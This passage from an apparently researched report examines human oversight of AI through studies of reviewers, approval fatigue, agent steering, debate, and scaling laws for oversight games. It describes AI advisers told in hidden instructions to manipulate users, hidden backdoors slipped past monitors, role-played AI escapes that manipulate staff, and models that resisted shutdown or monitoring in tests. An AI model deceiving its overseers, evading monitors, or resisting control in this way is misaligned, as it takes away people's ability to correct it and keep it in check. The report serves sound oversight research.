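| 10 times as fast | 19 hours | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 hours | 92% | 12.1 times |

The review takes ten hours in every row, but the company gives up more work in each successive row by waiting for it. At the original speed, ten hours is enough for a ninth of the other work on a second project. In the last row, it is enough for all the other work on eleven projects.

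Pistillo and colleagues apply the law to AI research. Each step that a company automates increases the gain from automating the next, so the company gives up more and more by keeping people involved. This adds to the pressure to automate the remaining steps, and companies have already delegated much of the research and its review to AI.

Amdahl's law counts only the time work spends waiting, though. Agents can start another project while a person reads, or carry on with the parts that are easy to undo, so review delays them much less. The limit then becomes the number of reviews the staff can do in a week. A company can therefore keep requiring a person's approval for a few irreversible decisions long after it stops being practical to require it for every action.

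### Competition to remove reviewers

A company without rivals might accept the delay that human oversight causes. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage to those that hand substantial control to AI, and might eventually be unable to compete at all.

This can happen without anyone deciding that oversight is worthless. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 20% a year with reviewers while the other grows by 30% without them. After ten years, the first company's share of their combined business has fallen from 50% to 31%, even though it kept all its reviewers. AI companies face even more pressure because, as Pistillo and colleagues report, they expect an early lead to last once AI models help build their successors.

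The argument assumes that a company earns more without reviewers. Whether it does depends on how much mistakes cost and who pays for them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as AI makes work cheap to carry out, profits will shift toward verifying it and taking responsibility for it. If so, a hospital or bank might pay extra for work that a competent person has checked.

Automation may also make oversight easier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine coding, producing more detailed logs than human workers would, and improving monitoring tools. It could widen the gap by increasing the amount of work to check and leaving researchers with less hands-on knowledge of it. Researchers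 might also spend the time they save making AI more capable. The paper proposes ways to measure these effects because it is still uncertain which will be stronger.

Competition is therefore unlikely to lead companies to remove every reviewer. It is most dangerous where outsiders would suffer most of the harm, because a company that removes a reviewer keeps the savings and bears only part of the risk. A severe loss of control would be such a case.

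### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in one role after another. No AI has to seize power or even want it, so this would be a passive loss of control.

They argue that these systems currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which gives them an implicit incentive to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. About 60% of US economic output is paid to workers, whose spending influences what companies produce. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have needed living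 followers, which has limited the damage they could do.

AI could weaken all of these links. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. People could still vote and politicians could still pass laws. But if politicians relied on AI to suggest those laws, draft them and explain what existing law means, they would have formal authority but very little real authority.

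Repairing one system can also weaken another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder version of this scenario, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the more extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs, which could plausibly end in human extinction.

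Owning the AI companies may not be enough for people to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more fundamentally that the scenario is too technologically deterministic. It includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. Their expectations can also change events, as when a rumour that a bank is failing causes the run that ruins it. Similarly, widespread fear of disempowerment could provoke the resistance that prevents it.

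This is a good reason not to treat the scenario as a forecast. But resistance needs leverage, and strikers have it only because their employer needs them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about what AI replaces, opposition will be most effective early, while the economy and the state still need people. Jedlička doesn't expect a calm alternative either, and criticises gradual scenarios for discounting the possibility of major social conflict.

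### Which parts an oversight layer could address

A human decision layer could help with the parts of gradual disempowerment that consist of identifiable decisions. Laws could require a person to approve a court judgment, a large investment or the use of force. In an army with many autonomous weapons, such a rule would preserve some chance that somebody refuses an unlawful order, if that person understands the order and is free to refuse it. Records of approvals could also show how far disempowerment has gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.

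The approval layer could do much less about changes that nobody proposes as a whole. Suppose 1,000 companies each ask a manager to approve replacing a fifth of the staff with AI. Every manager may understand the proposal perfectly and be right that it benefits the company. Together, their approvals reduce workers' power and the state's dependence on income tax, which no manager had the authority to decide. Cultural change is even harder to subject to approval, because it happens through millions of private choices about what to read and whom to talk to. Aligning each AI system with its user wouldn't solve this either, because people's collective influence could decline even if every system did what its user wanted.

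Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their proposed remedies, but they expect such limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. People have a stronger incentive to evade a limit when it sacrifices more value, and a country that enforces one may fall behind a country that doesn't, so they think success depends on international coordination. A stopgap could still be valuable if it slows the loss of human control while governments and companies need people enough to negotiate with them.

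## Studies of people who review AI decisions

AHRQ, a US government agency that studies the quality of health care, warns that people do not always review AI decisions as effectively and consistently as human oversight assumes. Researchers can measure how much reviewers miss by putting a known error into the work and counting how many people stop it. Experiments with programmers, physicians and data analysts give some idea of how large the problem is.

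### One dangerous command in a long session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, an AI monitor checks the commands instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two kinds of review. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

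Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this decline approval fatigue, meaning that people approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, though. Unless the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, the testers who saw it after 50 others may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least.

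At a catch rate of 13.6%, false reassurance cancels the benefit of review if it leads to 16% more activity by the agent.

### What the person adds to the monitor

A company could use both safeguards and require a command to get past the monitor and the person. Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused six that the monitor allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

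| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6% and reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 110.

If people's errors had been independent of the monitor's, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the monitor missed. They caught six. People refused about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the monitor were also harder for people to recognise. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce if all the commands were different. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands, and Anthropic doesn't report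 how many different commands there were.

Adding a person to the monitor cuts misses from 116 to 110, which reduces harm by about 5%. A company that let its agent do 6% more because a person was also checking would end up slightly worse off than with the monitor alone. Replacing the person with the monitor has a much larger effect. Anthropic found that teams using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Even if dangerous commands also rose by 25%, the number that got through would be about 16% of the number with human review alone.

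These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and fewer interruptions let its agents work for longer. It made auto mode the default on several of its plans the same month. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The testers had little at stake either. People working on their own code might be more careful, or more impatient to finish. Because each tester met only one dangerous command, the experiment can't show whether 14% of people are reliably careful or everybody is careful 14% of the time. A company could select the careful people in the first case but not in the second.

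None of this is likely to reverse the difference between 89% and 14%. But the dangerous commands were recognisable from their text, which suits an AI monitor, so the result is much weaker evidence about dangers that don't show up in a single command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Physicians and a failing AI

Approving a command takes one click, so it is easy to do without thinking, but a physician who has to make a diagnosis can't skip the judgement so easily. In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised trial that gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify heart sounds and then made the AI worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% as the AI's reliability went from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

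If the AI was wrong every time in the last block, the physicians must have overruled it in at least 58% of cases, because they could be right only by rejecting its answer. That is a far higher share of errors than the testers caught, although errors in the last block were constant rather than rare. The physicians were much worse at recognising that the system itself was failing, which would put later patients at risk too. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that it had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

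The figures also suggest roughly when human review improves accuracy. While the AI was 90% reliable, physicians using it reached about 81%, so the AI alone would apparently have done better. When it failed completely, the AI alone would have scored zero and the physicians scored 58%. If an AI is always in one of these two states, human review lowers accuracy by 9 points in the good state and raises it by 58 in the bad one, so it improves average accuracy only if the AI is broken more than about 13% of the time. A hospital may still want a reviewer to guard against a rarer failure, but it would have to accept more errors while the AI is working normally. The reviewer would be much more useful if they could recognise the failure and get the system switched off.

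The trial tested a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the failure was more abrupt than most real ones. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which may have made the cases harder regardless of the AI's output. Neely reports that the researchers call their findings initial evidence.

### Decisions with more than one defensible answer

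Dangerous commands and misread heart sounds are clearly errors, but many of an overseer's decisions have no single right answer. For example, a head of research may have to choose which of two reasonable safety tests should count more. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts make such decisions themselves when they work with an AI agent.

Researchers asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with Claude Code and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the decisions this involved: how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to cover, and how to weight them. Each had two defensible options, such as measuring yield per hectare or yield relative to cost. For each participant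 and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The participants didn't know about the coin flips. According to the German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them.

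The agent also had a randomly assigned preference on the final recommendation, but this had a much weaker effect, moving recommendations by 17 points, which could plausibly be chance. However, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. If it holds up, the agent influenced the outcome mainly through the choices that led to it. A company that reserves only the final decision for a person may therefore have too little oversight, because the agent's earlier choices may already have largely determined what the evidence appears to support.

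Participants mostly remembered their decisions accurately, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. An auditor reading those justifications would see experts giving sound reasons and would not know that many of them resulted from a coin flip.

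Both options were defensible, so someone in a hurry lost little by accepting the agent's suggestion, and the 86% should not be read as a failure rate. The agent may even have improved the work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of analyses from a comparison group working without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The comparison group was small, however, and only 50 participants used the agent. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

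If many teams use the same model and it consistently prefers one method, their results will agree more than the evidence warrants, and people who rely on them may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers have the same concern about AI safety reviews. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably affect how closely people followed the agent, so hiring more senior reviewers may not help.

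Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people a financial or emotional decision with one good option and three inferior ones, such as a fitness tracker that locks the buyer into a subscription. Some participants consulted a neutral AI adviser, some consulted one with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and others consulted one that had such an instruction and also used established techniques of influence. The two misaligned advisers shifted preferences toward the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called these two advisers helpful, so satisfaction with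 an adviser is poor evidence that its advice is sound.

The same problem may arise in government, where officials use risk scores, such as predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites a 2021 argument by Ben Green and Yiling Chen that such scores can alter how people make high-stakes decisions. A rule that officials may always depart from the score doesn't prevent this, because the score may already have changed what they pay attention to.

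### Average results of people working with AI

The results of a single experiment can depend heavily on the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

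People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
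|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to oversight that leaves the final decision to a person.

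A little arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Take a task with two possible answers, such as real or fake. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Then

accuracy together = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × c

With p at 73%, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's errors but overrules 20% of its correct answers brings the total down to about 69%, the same as in the hotel task. The reviewer improves on the AI only if

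c / f > p / (1 − p)

A reviewer improves the accuracy of an AI that is right 73% of the time only if they are more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who corrects half of that AI's errors still lowers overall accuracy if they overrule more than about 0.5% of its correct answers.

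This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but approving a dangerous action can be much worse than blocking a harmless one. If it does 50 times as much harm, the required ratio at 99% falls from 99 to about 2. A reviewer can therefore lower average accuracy and still reduce harm. The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly measured ordinary performance, so they don't show how well people prevent rare disasters. They also don't cover an AI that performs well but pursues the wrong goal. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that people may need to stay involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because an AI's values don't match theirs. In those cases, they say, the right comparison is with people working alone.

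Most of that AI was older than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and screen studies and extract data from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is reasonably good evidence that better AI has not by itself made people better at deciding when to overrule it.

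### Loss of skill

All of these experiments test people with the skills they have now, but reviewers who rely on AI for years may lose those skills or never acquire them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators of highly automated systems lose the practice they need to step in when required. It also cites studies that found people were less vigilant and worse at recognizing patterns after extended use of AI.

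Anthropic ran a randomised trial of how AI assistance affects learning among software developers. According to the trade publication PPC Land, 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library, some with AI assistance and some without. In a quiz on the concepts they had just used, those with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without. The AI group finished the task only slightly faster.

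A quiz taken right after a task can't show that experienced engineers forget what they already know, or that the AI group would miss more errors in a review. But reviewing code written with that library requires the knowledge the quiz tested. If engineers learn their trade mainly by approving an agent's work, the next generation of reviewers could start out catching a smaller share of errors than today's reviewers do. The researchers also note that not all reliance on AI is the same, so companies may be able to preserve learning by changing how people use it.

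### Remedies for reviewers

One popular remedy is to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, making people think before they can accept a suggestion. It is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The method has some support. *To Trust or to Think*, cited in Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), concluded that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

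Neely reports, however, that forming a view before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve performance in the physician trial. In the final block, the group that did this was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians in the trial, the 13-point difference may not mean that the technique does harm, but it is no evidence of a benefit. Some of the analysts also abandoned a side they had already taken, which suggests that having an opinion first offers limited protection. Recording first opinions could still be useful, because a company could then see how often its AI changes people's minds and in which direction.

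Planting errors is a well-established way to measure reviewers, and Anthropic used it to obtain its 13.6% figure. Neely proposes that companies also set thresholds at which the machine must defer. A reviewer must catch 29 planted errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of errors, and 299 in a row to show that they catch more than 99%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test.

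Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether planting errors makes people more careful, because each tester encountered only one dangerous command and didn't know to expect it. Planting errors could plausibly help, since people are more likely to miss errors that they rarely see. But a reviewer who catches planted errors because they are frequent may do worse once the planting stops.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend breaks and rotation to reduce reviewers' fatigue, and Anthropic's figures give a rough limit on how much these could help. If fatigue explains the entire decline in the catch rate, keeping reviewers as fresh as they were early in a session would raise the rate from 5% to 17%. The share of dangerous commands that got through would fall from 95% to 83%, which reduces harm by only about an eighth, so breaks and rotation alone are not enough for this kind of task.

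People may oversee AI better if they are asked for approval less often. Anthropic reports that in everyday use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with a request that describes a whole piece of work, though it doesn't show how often they catch dangerous plans, since a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. Fewer requests would also leave more time for each. Duke Health's *Comment* on medical AI describes a proposal in which having time to assess the AI's output is one of the conditions for meaningful oversight.

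Separating the user from the overseer is also mainly a proposal so far. It removes an obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic's testers had no project of their own to finish and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so conflicts of interest can't be the main reason people miss such commands, at least in that setting. An independent reviewer may also know less about the work than the user, which would offset some of the benefit.

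Dividing the work between people and AI has somewhat better support. Each handles the parts they are better at, instead of both making the same decision. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, and the average gain over the better of the human or AI working alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their 2026 analysis found an association between division of labour and better results, but they stress that it doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, because experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. For a human decision layer, this approach would mean giving people the questions on which they still outperform the AI, and someone would have to measure which questions those are.

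Another possibility is to change the AI's behaviour. After the study of data analysts, the researchers suggested that agents should present the strongest arguments for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Turner recommends instructing an agent to make its choices explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These ideas fit the finding that the agent influenced people mostly through the earlier choices, but the study didn't test them. Ordinary explanations have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but this doesn't show that they help people outperform a stronger AI.

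A company can also monitor for system failures itself instead of relying on individual reviewers to notice them. The paper on the physician trial favours controls at the organisational level, where patterns can be monitored across thousands of decisions. A physician who disagrees with the AI on four heart sounds out of ten may put it down to a run of difficult patients, but a hospital that sees disagreement rise from 10% to 40% across 1,000 patients has good reason to investigate, even before anyone knows who was right. This monitoring doesn't require physicians to be more vigilant, but they do need to keep making their own diagnoses. If they simply adopt the AI's answers, the disagreement rate will stay low however badly the AI performs.

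## Experiments on weaker overseers of stronger AI

Most of the reviewers in those studies knew enough to recognise the errors they were shown. A head of research judging a successor more capable than herself may not know enough to recognise its errors, however alert she is. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people, usually helped by AI, judge work they couldn't judge alone.

In an encouraging early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022) let people chat with an unreliable language model while they worked on difficult tasks. The people did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. But nobody had told the model to argue for wrong answers. In later experiments, researchers told models to do this, because an overseer most needs help when the AI is wrong and persuasive.

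### How debate and consultancy work

Suppose a judge has to answer a question about a science-fiction story without reading it. There are two possible answers, and two copies of an AI model have read the story. A debate then goes like this:

1. Researchers assign one answer to each copy, so one of them has to defend the wrong answer.
2. Both copies write a short argument at the same time, with quotations from the story.
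3. Software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text.
4. The copies read each other's arguments and write new ones, for three rounds in all.
5. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

In consultancy, only one copy of the model argues, and it defends a single answer that is wrong half the time. The judge asks it questions between rounds without knowing whether that answer is right.

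Debate relies on the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, whereas in consultancy the judge has to find the consultant's mistakes without help.

### Judges who can't see the text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both methods on questions of this kind, with people and AI models as judges. The share of correct answers was:

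| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

People judged almost as well from a debate of at most 900 words as from reading the story. They could also tell fairly well when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were correct. About 77% of the rest must have been correct. A company could accept the confident judgements and check the others more carefully, but about a third of all the errors would be among the judgements it accepted.

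Khan and colleagues also made the AI models more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of an argument and using the most convincing one. This raised AI judges' accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancy. Training debaters to win may therefore lead to more truthful answers, while training a lone adviser to win approval may make it better at deceiving. The experiment didn't test this, because it selected among arguments rather than training the models to win.

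Letting human judges ask the debaters questions did not change the judges' accuracy. When they chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the debater defending the right one had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

Quotations may explain much of the debates' success. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that in Khan and colleagues' data, verified quotations alone helped AI judges more than quotations and arguments together. Debaters could quote from a successor's training examples, but they would have nothing to quote about how the successor will behave next year.

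Earlier debate experiments on the same kind of reading task had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, debates between humans didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy in two 2022 studies. In a 2023 study, skilled human debaters helped judges but GPT-4 debaters didn't.

### Judges who lack the ability

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information, but an overseer of advanced AI may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. In six of them, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All the judges were AI models, and most were weaker than the debaters.

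Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser is wrong half the time. On the three tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, debate also passed the harder test of beating a judge who answered alone, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the text worked better than debate, even when the judge was weak.

On the text tasks where nothing was hidden, debate brought little or no benefit. One of the two middling judges improved, while the other's change was too small to distinguish from chance. The weakest judge and a judge as capable as the debaters both did worse with a debate than without one.

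The logic puzzles suggest why. Kenton and colleagues read 12 transcripts in which their strongest judge chose wrongly, and in 11 of them the judge made a logical error. Often the debater with the right answer had pointed out the flaw in the other's argument. So debate can bring the decisive point to an overseer's attention, which answers part of the displacement argument, but it doesn't make the overseer able to use that point.

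They also analysed a version of consultancy in which the AI argues for the answer it believes, which is closer to ordinary work with a research agent. The judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. On the reading tasks the consultant was right 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would look accurate without correcting any of its mistakes.

Adding an opponent made the judges much better at noticing when the AI had chosen wrongly, but it also made them reject more of its correct answers. On the reading tasks, they rejected so many correct answers that they became less accurate overall. Adding an opponent may still be worthwhile if approving a bad successor is much worse than delaying a good one.

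A single persuasive AI can also mislead people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models argued for true or false claims. When people were unsure, the models were equally persuasive either way. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. However, only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of answers were both confident and correct. An overseer who consults AI because a question is beyond her will rarely start out both confident and correct.

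### Scores for the overseer and the overseen

Whether oversight works also depends on how far behind the overseer is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rank players. They had AI models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. Every model received one score as overseer, G, and another as opponent, H. The scores predict the result:

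probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

With equal scores, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

These are scores for skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues compared them with a general score from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. They expected skill to stay flat until a model can play the game, then rise with general ability, then level off once there is nothing left to learn. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are. Scores in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

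In the four oversight games, greater general ability helped the two sides unequally. The last column estimates how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's job | Who gains more from greater ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of six | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Overseer | 51.7% |
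| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is by far the highest, but a judge who guessed at random would score 50%. The other three figures are low, even though ability helped the overseer more in two of those games. An overseer gains from this only if it becomes more capable, and here it is 400 points behind.

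The coding game's results are less discouraging than they look in the figure. More capable opponents won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from more capable models were no harder to detect. But these were simple backdoors in single programs, often obvious to a human reader, while real attacks can be spread across many files.

### What a chain of overseers adds

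The success rates in the table already account for help from a chain of overseers. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, much as in iterated amplification. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step.

Suppose the first overseer is 800 points behind the final model in general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with ability. Suppose also that the game gives the overseer a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. In a single step, the overseer is effectively 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, every overseer is effectively 400 points ahead and succeeds 91% of the time, so all four succeed 68% of the time.

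Now suppose the game favours the opponent by 200 points. A single large step succeeds 0.3% of the time, and four smaller steps succeed less than 0.01% of the time. Each smaller step is easier than the large one, but still so likely to fail that adding more steps lowers the overall chance of success. A company would therefore need to know which side its method of oversight favours before deciding to build a chain.

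The calculation treats the steps as independent. It also makes the very strong assumption that an overseer who wins a game has produced a model fit to oversee the next one. If a monitor finds a backdoor, the company has avoided one piece of sabotage and has good evidence that the model that wrote it shouldn't oversee anything. Someone still has to make that model trustworthy, which winning the game doesn't do.

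### What the games leave out

Engels and colleagues hope that the same method, applied to realistic oversight, could one day estimate the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. The current results don't estimate that probability, so a 9.4% success rate for oversight in Wargames doesn't mean that a real AI would escape nine times out of ten.

A third AI model narrated each wargame and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped, so the results presumably depend partly on how that model tends to tell stories. For example, the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the transcripts as someone for the AI to manipulate. The AI also only had to describe an escape, which is much easier than carrying one out.

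The opponents in all of these experiments were following instructions to play a part. Developers had trained many of the debaters to be honest, which may have made them unusually poor liars and made debate look more effective than it is. A model with aims of its own might argue for a falsehood more skilfully, or two debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. Some models have resisted shutdown or monitoring in tests, though OpenAI notes that its own evidence on monitoring comes largely from models that testers had told to evade it.

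Researchers could also score each game because someone, or at least the narrator, had decided what counted as the right result. For many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, nobody can determine the right result in time for it to be useful.

### Judging safety research

Choosing which safety research to pursue is one of those decisions. A company that relies on AI to improve its safety methods has to tell promising proposals from weak ones long before it knows which would work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models make these choices the way experienced researchers do.

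An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. Every other model was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way, so the test is weak evidence of which model is better. The results do suggest that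 this kind of judgement hasn't improved automatically along with models' other abilities.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that score and its overall score of 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. More time to reason raised its overall score from 48% to 60%.

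The human judgments used as the standard are also unreliable. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed with those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The 77% figure applies to cases that Baig and colleagues selected because someone had found them clear. Even in those cases, the "right" answer is one researcher's opinion, and a model that disagrees with it could have picked the better project. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

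Suppose a person using such a model is right 77% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on about 55% of pairs. The person is right 83% of the time when they agree and 69% of the time when they disagree. The person should therefore never switch to the model's choice merely because the model disagrees, but a disagreement is a good reason to look again. The data analysts in the earlier study, who mostly adopted whatever the agent favoured, would lose accuracy with an adviser like this one.

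### Where results can correct the AI

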